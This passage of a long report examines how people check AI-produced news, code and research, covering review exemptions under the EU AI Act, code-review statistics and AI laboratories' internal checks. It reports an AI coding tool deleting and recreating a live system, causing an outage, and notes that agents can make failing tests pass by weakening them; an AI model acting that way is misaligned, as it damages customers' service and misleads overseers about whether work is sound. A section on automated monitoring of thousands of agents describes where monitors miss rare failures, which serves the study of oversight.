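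Those percentages overstate how often the scripts contained serious errors, because testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. But within 48 hours of the launch in December 2025, staff had found problems the testers were looking for, including misattributed and invented quotations, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

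The *Post* replied that this is how companies develop digital products, and that the feature was openly a trial version. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the podcast would continue. A product manager at a rival told Tani that users often ask for personalised news, so there may well be demand. But no editor can read every script first if each listener gets a different one within moments. The only practical human check on such a product is to test a sample before launch, and here the testers could not stop the release. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reported that the app advises listeners to verify the podcast against its source material, which leaves them to do checks an editor would normally do.

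### The European exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act's timetable, the disclosure duty applies from 2 August 2026.

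The labelling exemption makes sense for a newspaper that edits carefully. If an editor has checked a machine-drafted report of a council meeting and the newspaper is legally responsible for it, readers gain little from a label that suggests nobody read it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for the review, because they can then leave the label off.

A publisher can save more by claiming a review that hardly took place. The exemption doesn't require reviewers to open any source or be given a minimum amount of time, and it has no equivalent of Article 14's list of what people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to do. The British local sites show how little the claim can mean, since a company owns them and their terms already promise professional review. If a publisher in the EU made the same promise, a regulator would have to show that the review was missing or too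 slight to count. A story like the Enfield one would be useful evidence, but a false story without an obvious blunder might never attract attention.

A Belgian case from 2025, before the duty applied, shows how editorial practice can differ from what a publisher claims. Ventures Media, which publishes *Elle* and *Marie Claire* in Belgium, ran AI-generated articles under the names of invented journalists. After the broadcaster VRT asked about them, the articles carried a notice saying that AI had generated the content and the editorial team had reviewed and edited it. But Tobitt records that an executive told VRT the articles had not been editorially reviewed. The exemption could have covered the articles only if the notice was true, and readers had no way to tell whether it was.

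Even editors who review AI drafts in good faith may miss too many errors. When the technology site CNET tried an AI writing tool in late 2022, its editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After someone pointed out errors in one story, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41. Most of the corrections seem to have been minor, and the tool is now old. But all 77 stories had undergone human review in the ordinary sense, so the exemption would have applied to them.

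As it stands, Article 50(4) benefits anyone who can plausibly claim to have reviewed the text. Regulators would do more to encourage real review by asking for a record of who read each article, what they changed and which sources they opened. A newspaper with a reputation to lose has other reasons to edit well, but a site can hold editorial responsibility on paper even when nobody can reach the person responsible. When Press Gazette wrote to London News North, the message to its contact address bounced.

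### Detection software and quotation checks

Press Gazette also sells a possible remedy, a detection service called MadeByHumans. It developed the service with Flip-Pay, the company that runs its paywall, and each owns half. The service runs several AI detectors on each article and photograph before publication. If they find signs of AI, an editor has to override the warning to publish, and the system records the override, according to Press Gazette. Articles that pass get a "human made" badge.

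The recorded override is useful regardless of the detectors' accuracy, because someone has to make a decision and the publisher can later see that they made it. But Press Gazette's announcement gives no error rates. Press Gazette has a financial interest in the scandals it reports, and it cited its own detector's results in the story about the Enfield mix-up, though the place names were convincing evidence on their own. The announcement also says the service helps publishers comply with the "EU Data Act", but the labelling rule is in the AI Act.

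In a busy newsroom, false alarms would soon lead many editors to override the software's warnings without checking them. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles a day, one article in 1,000 breaks the site's AI rules, and the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Editors would see about 20 false warnings for each real breach.

A detector works best where the rule is about who wrote the text, but editors still have to decide whether its result matters. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who had broken the newspaper's rules by using AI to condense a longer draft. The detector Pangram had classed the column as 79 per cent AI. The same month it classed a column in *The Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100 per cent AI, and the newspaper defended publishing it on the grounds that the opinion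 was his own.

Ordinary identity checks may work better for catching contributors who don't exist. The *Mississippi Free Press* published a column by a nonexistent contributor in April 2026, and its opinion editor grew suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match the author's. He then found that the author's social media links were dead or had never existed, which he could have discovered before publication. He considers AI detectors unreliable. *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine that nearly filled an issue with such articles, now uses detection software, but it also vets new writers and checks facts early.

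None of this would have done much about the false quotations at Ars Technica or in *The Future of Truth*. The writers say both texts were human-written, and one or two invented sentences give a detector little text to analyse. A detector also can't catch a quotation that a journalist invents without AI.

Comparing quotations directly with their sources is simpler. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a verification process that includes checking quotations against documents and calling sources back, alongside AI detection. For a written source, the author can attach the original to each quotation, and a program can search it for the exact words. This would have exposed the false quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog and Barrett's book, and shown that Broussard's remark wasn't in the book Rosenbaum cited. The search takes seconds, so an editor can repeat it after the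 last change to the text to catch any quotations an AI tool has altered.

To check a quotation from a spoken interview, an editor needs a recording or a phone call to the source. Some publishers don't like to read quotations back to sources, who may try to withdraw an embarrassing remark, but an editor can ask whether the interview took place and what it covered without offering to change the words. Quotations from anonymous sources are harder to check, because the author may be the only person who knows whom to call. Mullin's first question to Rosenbaum was a request for a citation for a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and an editor could have asked for the same citation before the book was printed.

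## Reviewing code before it is merged

Programmers can test code by running it, which editors can't do with a news story. Most software teams have a server build the program and run its automated tests whenever someone submits a pull request, a step called continuous integration (CI). CI catches changes that break something a test covers, and the human reviewer has to look for all other problems.

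### What a code reviewer looks for

Suppose a pull request adds discount codes to an online shop. The reviewer sees the author's description and the added and deleted lines, and first asks whether the shop needs the change. She then traces how the new lines handle awkward cases, such as an expired code or two codes on one order. She checks whether the tests would fail if the program calculated the discount wrongly, and whether a customer could abuse the codes. She may also remember that a colleague wrote the same calculation last year in a file that isn't part of this change.

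AI tools are worst at that last kind of check, because much of what a team knows about its code is not written down. They are better at spotting small slips, which leaves people more time to consider the purpose and design of a change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent of developers said their reviews had shifted towards purpose and design, and 14 per cent disagreed. Some had little choice, since 56 per cent also said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request solves the right problem.

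Review also spreads knowledge, so a developer who has read the discount code can repair it when its author is on holiday. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", so he was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended. Half of the survey respondents said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28 per cent disagreed. Respondents were split on whether it still helps them understand their own codebase.

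Careful review matters more when an AI agent, which can carry out a whole programming task, writes the code, because the person submitting it may not understand how it works. About a quarter of survey respondents said that, at least half the time, they dealt with people who couldn't explain or justify their changes. If the reviewer only skims such a change, the team owns code that none of its members understand.

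### How doubling output changed review at one company

The best-documented case of code arriving faster than people can read it comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. He et al. obtained the company's records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used AI coding tools. The company paid for the tools without limiting their use, so its gains are probably larger than most firms can expect.

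The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI tools, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading, because the first developers to adopt the tools were already much more productive. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while comparable colleagues go from 20 to 22, her output has grown by 30 per cent and theirs by 10, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18 per cent (1.30 divided by 1.10).

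By this method, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and reached roughly 1.5 times its old level with the heavier use of April 2026. Two stricter versions of the calculation gave smaller and less certain effects. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so it is more certain that output rose than by how much.

The whole company shared one pool of reviewers, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison and could only follow the review totals over time. For every 100 pull requests submitted in early 2025, the company was submitting 310 by April 2026. The table applies the company's review shares to these numbers.

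| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89 (89%) | 211 (68%) |
| Given a substantive review, with a written comment | 39 (39%) | 65 (21%) |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 (19%) | 260 (84%) |
| Reviewed by nobody but the author or an AI tool | 11 (11%) | 99 (32%) |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more. Output grew even faster, so the share of changes that were reviewed fell, and the number that no second person had reviewed rose about ninefold. The number of reviewers also grew, but the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Reviewers seem to have had little more time for close reading and to have handled the extra work by approving it quickly.

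Reviewers did not give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to decision. Human review coverage fell for all kinds of code because there was too much code to review.

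Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Average waiting times fell, but waits for a substantive review did not. The slowest tenth of changes with such a review took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved version of the change) to merge before volume rose, and more than about 73 hours in 2026.

### What merge and revert counts can miss

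Although people were checking less of the code, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The share of all pull requests that developers eventually merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because it measures the decisions of the reviewers whose care is in doubt. A team that approved every change without reading it would have a very high merge rate. Reverts are more informative, but the share of pull requests reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. At the usage levels of April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so the company had more changes to undo even though the revert rate had improved.

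A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is best. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, developers may prefer to fix the fault and keep the change. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the shared store for one project's code) than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The difference between the two increases is small enough to be chance, so these developers were probably just busier.

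That comparison leaves out repairs made by colleagues or in other repositories, and faults that surface after two weeks, the longest period the researchers checked. None of the measures covers outages or how hard the code will be to change next year, so damage that takes longer to appear remains possible.

### Why studies of public code disagree

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone can read the reviews. Yet researchers who counted these reviews reached very different figures for how much AI work goes unreviewed.

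*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined AIDev, a public collection of pull requests made with coding agents. Among merged pull requests that people submitted with an agent's help, 79 per cent had no comment or review from anyone except the submitter and bots. The figure was 20 per cent for merged human work in the same projects and 1.3 per cent for pull requests from agents' own accounts.

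The gap between 79 and 1.3 per cent probably has more to do with which account submits the code than with how carefully people review it. Suppose Maria asks an agent to fix a bug, reads the result and comments that it looks fine. Her comment counts as a response from another person if the agent submitted the fix from its own account. If the agent used Maria's account, the same review doesn't count because she is recorded as the author.

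Gao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted pull requests got the least attention when they came from newcomers, meaning people who had written none of the project's existing code. About 87 per cent of newcomers' merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside response, and the average one was merged in a little over four hours. Among pull requests made without AI, newcomers' got the most reviews. The researchers suspect that the AI-assisted changes were easier tasks. The way they identified newcomers may also have affected the result, because they looked only at who had contributed before each project's first AI-assisted pull request. Someone who joined later and now runs the project would still count as a newcomer.

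Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed 33,596 agent-made pull requests from the same collection. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent were reviewed only by agents, and 16 per cent had a human participant. So 84 per cent had no visible human review, compared with about 56 per cent without a human response when all the groups in Gao and colleagues' study are combined. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Duma and colleagues treated a silently approved pull request as unreviewed because the records did not distinguish it from one that nobody had opened. Gao and colleagues counted any comment or review from another person as a human response.

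Counting agents' replies as review greatly changes the result and can make agents' work seem more closely scrutinised than people's. In projects with both agent-made and human-made pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the agents' pull requests had some review, compared with 65 per cent of the people's. After removing the pull requests that only agents had reviewed, they found a human participant on about 30 per cent of each kind. Many of these projects evidently record little human review, whoever wrote the code.

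Even 30 per cent overstates how much of the agents' work people reviewed carefully. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work in these projects were instructions to an agent, for example to fix the formatting, compared with under 2 per cent of those on human work. People may give such instructions after reading the code carefully, or by reflex. The remaining comments included detailed criticism, but also "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

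In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked a different collection of pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests made by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for those made by humans. This suggests that the AIDev figures, which describe the early months of coding agents, are already out of date.

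However, for 40 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 per cent for human work. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than human work, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. The developer is better counted as an author, because someone who misunderstood the problem when instructing the agent is likely to approve a solution to the wrong problem.

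Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and others, who found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. Both trends can be real, because a project can have a person look at more of its pull requests while each reviewer looks less closely.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

A company can order its staff to review more code, but open-source projects often depend on volunteers. A stranger can now use AI to produce, in minutes, a long pull request that takes a volunteer an evening to understand.

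Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, many of whom they found through open-source projects. Seventy-eight per cent had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-authored ones became common. About 61 per cent called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 26 per cent called them a major one.

Some of the harm falls on honest newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and others estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Some reviewers in the survey have also stopped teaching. One no longer writes long explanations for work that looks like unedited AI output, and first asks newcomers to show that they understand the change. This saves the reviewer time, but a beginner who used AI carefully may get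 less explanation than beginners used to.

Some projects have started to write rules for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required a person to be involved and 51 per cent required disclosure. Disclosure helps reviewers decide what to look for, but it doesn't reduce how much they have to read. Projects can reduce that by limiting how many pull requests one person may have open, or by asking contributors to discuss a change before they write it.

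### What reviewers want to see before they approve

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI, first for human work and then for AI work.

| Type of change | Likely to accept, human-authored | Likely to accept, AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
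| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Login and security code | 8% | 5% |

The biggest drop is for reorganised code, known as refactoring. Refactoring is supposed to change nothing a user can see, but tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover, so reviewers used to rely partly on the author's word. They hardly trusted anyone's word on security code, so AI made less difference there. The questions about AI always came second and mentioned a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits.

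Before starting a detailed review of AI-generated code, two-thirds of respondents wanted CI checks to pass and 57 per cent wanted a clear statement of intent. About 42 per cent looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a pull request was a vague, generic AI-written description, followed by missing tests and large changes that the author had not split up.

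Rahman, Alam and colleagues' *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a second paper from the same survey, covers how reviewers decide whether to approve a change. Thinking through the critical cases themselves was what most often satisfied 29 per cent of respondents when they reviewed human work and 55 per cent when they reviewed AI work. An agent often writes the tests as well as the code, so the tests may repeat the code's misunderstanding and still pass. If reviewers couldn't settle a doubt in the time available, 19 per cent would typically block a human-authored change and 44 per cent an AI-authored one.

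These are people's own accounts of what they do, and their behaviour may be less strict. A reviewer may intend to think through every critical case but still approve the thirtieth pull request of the week after a glance. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. At the company in He and colleagues' study, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment.

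Asking the author for evidence takes less work than asking the reviewer to find it. The survey by Newman and colleagues is consistent with this. When respondents ranked measures by how helpful they were, they most often placed having authors review their own work before submitting it in the top two. Respondents who used AI to review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### Whether people should read code at all

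StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' computer systems, has gone furthest in removing human review. Newman and colleagues quote its instruction to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." OpenAI has also built software with little human involvement.

StrongDM relies on testing instead. By its own account, its staff write scenarios, each describing a user's task from beginning to end. The company stores them apart from the code so that agents can't tailor a program to the tests. It runs the program through the scenarios many times and estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user, with a language model helping to judge. It built working imitations of services such as Slack, a workplace messaging system, so that it can run thousands of trials without disturbing the real services.

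Testing code with scenarios instead of reading it is a more serious proposal than skipping review. A reader has to imagine what the program will do with an expired discount code, whereas a scenario runs the program with one. Scenarios can also run again after every change, but people can't reread the whole program each time.

A test scenario can reveal only the failures its author thought to test for. A program may satisfy every user and still write passwords to an unprotected file or contain a backdoor that an attacker planted. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, both require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues report that both organisations do this for security and because they want a person to be responsible.

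The argument about responsibility depends on how well the approver has reviewed the change. An approver who never opened it can take the blame for an outage but can't explain what went wrong. To be responsible in a useful sense, a person must know what the change is for, have seen evidence that it works, and be able to undo it at any hour. They needn't have read every line of a routine change. StrongDM's staff could meet much of this standard through their scenarios, though they would have to rely on an agent to explain the code if something unforeseen went wrong.

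Much therefore depends on how completely a team can describe what it wants, and how easily it can notice and reverse mistakes. Scenarios suit an internal reporting tool whose users will complain about a wrong total. They are riskier for access-control software, where a serious flaw may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. None of the studies above compares the errors that got through in similar projects with and without human readers, so neither side has a direct test to cite.

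### Failures in production

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, and customers lost access for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one region and one service, which customers use to examine their costs. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

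The two accounts are compatible. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, and its remedy suggests that a second person might have prevented it too. But reviewing code before a merge might not have helped, because the damage came from an action on a live system. A team that reviews every pull request but lets agents act directly on production leaves the riskier step unreviewed.

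In March the newspaper reported that engineers in Amazon's retail business had met to discuss a series of outages, and that a briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Outsiders can't check this without the incident reports, and Amazon has an interest in how the outages are explained because it sells such tools.

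One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described a failure that passed review. An AI-written change to an email product fixed the reported problem but damaged the view that people use nearly all of the time to read their mail. The team noticed the damage only after merging the change. The change matched its description, so a reviewer who checked only that would have approved it.

Such cases show how AI-assisted changes fail, but nobody can work out a failure rate from the incidents that newspapers report. People also broke production systems long before they had agents.

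### A review rule that sorts changes by risk

Suppose a team receives 300 pull requests a week and its members can spend 60 hours a week reviewing. Spread evenly, that is 12 minutes each, which is too little for a change to the payment system and more than a corrected spelling needs. The team could adopt this rule instead:

| Class | What falls into it | Who reads it, and what the author supplies | Weekly load |
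|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Login, payments, customer data, database structure, settings for live systems | Someone who knows that part of the code reads every line; the author supplies a test that failed before the change and a way to undo it | 30 changes at 45 minutes: 22.5 hours |
| Ordinary | New behaviour, refactoring, performance, any edit to an existing test | One person other than the author; the author states the purpose and explains how they checked the result | 120 changes at 15 minutes: 30 hours |
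| Routine | Documentation, formatting, newly added tests | CI and an AI reviewer; a person reads one in ten, chosen at random | 15 changes at 10 minutes: 2.5 hours |

The total is 55 hours, which leaves five for unexpected work. A program assigns each change a risk class based on the files affected, so the author can't choose a lower one. Changes over 400 lines go back to the author to be split, unless a reviewer agrees that they can't be. The developer who instructed an agent counts as the author and can't be the second reader. Any action an agent takes directly on a live system needs the same approval as a high-risk change.

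A rule based on size would have let the forty-line change from the first section, which deleted customers' saved addresses, merge without anyone reading it. Under the rule in this section, someone who knows the code reads every line because the change touches customer data. An agent's 300-line refactoring goes to one reader, who asks how the author knows that the program still behaves as before. If the author can't answer, the reader sends the change back instead of spending an hour finding out. Edits to existing tests count as ordinary changes because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test.

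Under this rule, people review 165 of the 300 changes, or 55 per cent. That is less than the 68 per cent at He and colleagues' company, but the team knows which changes nobody reads and has time to read the others.

The routine class is the weak point, and the random sample tests it. At 15 audits a week, the team needs 20 weeks to collect the 300 error-free audits that would support an error rate below one in a hundred. Until then, it should keep the class narrow. If the number of pull requests doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, the high-risk and ordinary classes alone will need 105 hours of review a week. Relabelling ordinary changes as routine would only hide the shortage of reviewers, so the team will have to let changes wait or accept fewer of them.

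## Checking AI-produced work inside AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents to other companies' developers and also use them in-house to write software, run experiments and prove theorems. Models review much of the code, experiments are scored or judged by a researcher, and a proof-checking program tests some of the theorems. Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from the companies.

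### Code that models write and review

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that the company's records can trace to Claude. Estimates of 90 per cent or more by Anthropic's leaders also include scripts and experimental code. In January a company spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a range of 70 to 90 per cent. None of these figures measures how much of the code a second person read.

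Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, but the extra lines still have to be checked. An automated Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic says that engineers direct and review Claude's work, and that human review has become a bottleneck. It gives no figure for the share of changes that someone other than the author reads, or for the time spent reading them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate its human review coverage in the way that He and colleagues could for the company they studied.

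The best evidence for the automated reviewer comes from a retrospective test. Anthropic found that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company's checks at the time had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But the test leaves out the bugs that people caught. Suppose people catch 60 of every 100 bugs and Claude would catch a third of the other 40. Together they would catch about 73, but Claude alone might catch anywhere from 13 to 73, depending on how many of the first 60 it would also find. The result supports adding Claude to the human reviewers, but it doesn't show whether a manager should remove them.

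Anthropic reports that its staff also intervened less often in internal coding sessions with Claude, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The continuing decline in corrections may show that the code works, as Anthropic takes it to, or that people have stopped looking closely. Less careful checking could also raise Anthropic's success rate, because a Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction.

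An outcome that people can measure without reading the code is stronger evidence. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. Reading 800 fixes at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and Anthropic doesn't say how many the supervising engineer read. The drop in errors shows that the fixes worked as intended, but it wouldn't reveal damage elsewhere.

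One team at OpenAI has made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a few engineers built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. AI agents produced about a million lines in some 1,500 pull requests, or roughly 670 lines each. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". The agent that wrote a change reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. Agents often merge the change too. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* lists "zero human code reviews" as one of the team's founding constraints, which is stricter than OpenAI's own wording.

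The team has put its effort into other checks. Programs reject code that breaks the team's rules on structure and naming. For each change, an agent can start a separate copy of the product, reproduce a reported bug, fix it and record videos of the failure and the fix. Few of these checks block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, mistakes are quick to correct and waiting loses too much time, though he says it would be irresponsible for a team with low output to let changes through so freely.

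The policy is less risky for an internal product with a few hundred users than it would be for access-control software like StrongDM's. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code until they had agents do that too. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent such code will remain over several years. He also doesn't say what review OpenAI requires for ChatGPT or for the software that trains its models.

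### Monitoring thousands of agents

Automated checks can cover more work than any human staff could read. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

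Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one to two million.

This is the strongest part of the laboratories' case, since the realistic alternative to automated monitoring at this scale is no monitoring. But people receive the cases that the system ranks highest, so they can't see what it ranked too low. A random sample of a few hundred transcripts would expose common failures but almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million, so the company would also need to plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many reach a person. Models that check similar models may also share their mistakes, which the next section discusses.

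### Measuring how much research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude now does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where humans have none. At AL3, a model does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

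Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-made work is risky. For instance, a model might take "Claude ran the experiments" as evidence that Claude led the work, when a researcher had specified every experiment in an unrecorded conversation. The ratings also don't measure how well people supervised. A researcher who reruns Claude's analysis and one who glances at its summary could both appear in the index as supervisors of AL4 work.

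To check the 26 per cent figure, an outsider would need the underlying records and the written instructions for rating them. Several people could then rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers, and ask the staff involved what happened. With 300 tasks, sampling error would be about five percentage points either way, small enough to confirm that the true share is far above February's. The raters would also need to apply the same method to February's records, in case a change of rating model explained part of the rise.

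Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. That access should be enough to test the 25% figure independently. Without such a test, the figure remains a company's estimate of its own product's contribution. The estimate may still be accurate, and Anthropic published its doubts along with it, but the company chose the records, the method and what to release.

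### Research with and without an answer key

Research is much easier to check when its results can be scored. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each approach was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the score measured success only on that problem. A further test showed that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

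When a task has no score, someone has to judge whether the work answers the question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished studies, so the answers weren't available to look up. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the studies had a similar outcome.

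The original authors were unusually well-qualified reviewers because they had worked on the same questions. But they may have preferred their own approach, and two studies are too few to estimate a failure rate. Vincent (2026), in *Autonomous AI research is still far away*, presents the result as contradicting what OpenAI and Anthropic assume. The result conflicts less with Anthropic's published position than Vincent suggests, because Anthropic also says that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

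Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement, with a control. For 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful direction, it showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of the session, preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, so it evidently doesn't favour models regardless of merit. The 64 per cent result is still modest, because in about a third of cases the model's suggestion was no better than a step already known to be unhelpful.

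### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof. A person or a model can write out a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. A peer reviewer, by contrast, reads a proof written for people, which leaves out steps that experts can supply, and decides whether to believe it.

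| Question | Lean | Peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Checks every step | Concentrates on doubtful steps and may miss an error |
| Does the proof contain gaps or extra assumptions? | Can list them, if someone asks | Has to notice them in the text |
| Does the formal statement say what the paper claims? | Can't tell | Has to compare the two |
| Is the result new, and does the paper credit earlier work? | Can't tell | Judges from knowledge of the field |
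| Can other mathematicians follow and use it? | Can't tell | Finds out by trying |

The second row matters because Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with a placeholder and build on it, or declare something as a new axiom instead of proving it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a simple command reveals added axioms. Checking that the formal statement matches the claim is harder, because a mismatch produces no error message.

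The unsolved twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes exactly two apart, such as 11 and 13. A model might write in Lean that, however far you count, there are always two larger primes at most two apart, but omit the requirement that they be different numbers. Any prime paired with itself would then meet the condition. The proof would take a few lines and the kernel would correctly accept it, but the conjecture would remain unproved. A mathematician who read the formal statement carefully would see the problem without reading the proof. Lean saves reviewers the most time by sparing them the proof, which is usually much longer than the statement and its definitions.

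Lean also cannot show whose idea a proof uses. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, which *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described as solutions or major progress on old open problems. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the proofs. The year before, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A formal check would have passed those solutions because they were correct, but it would not have exposed the false claim that they were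 new.

### The 722 manuscripts

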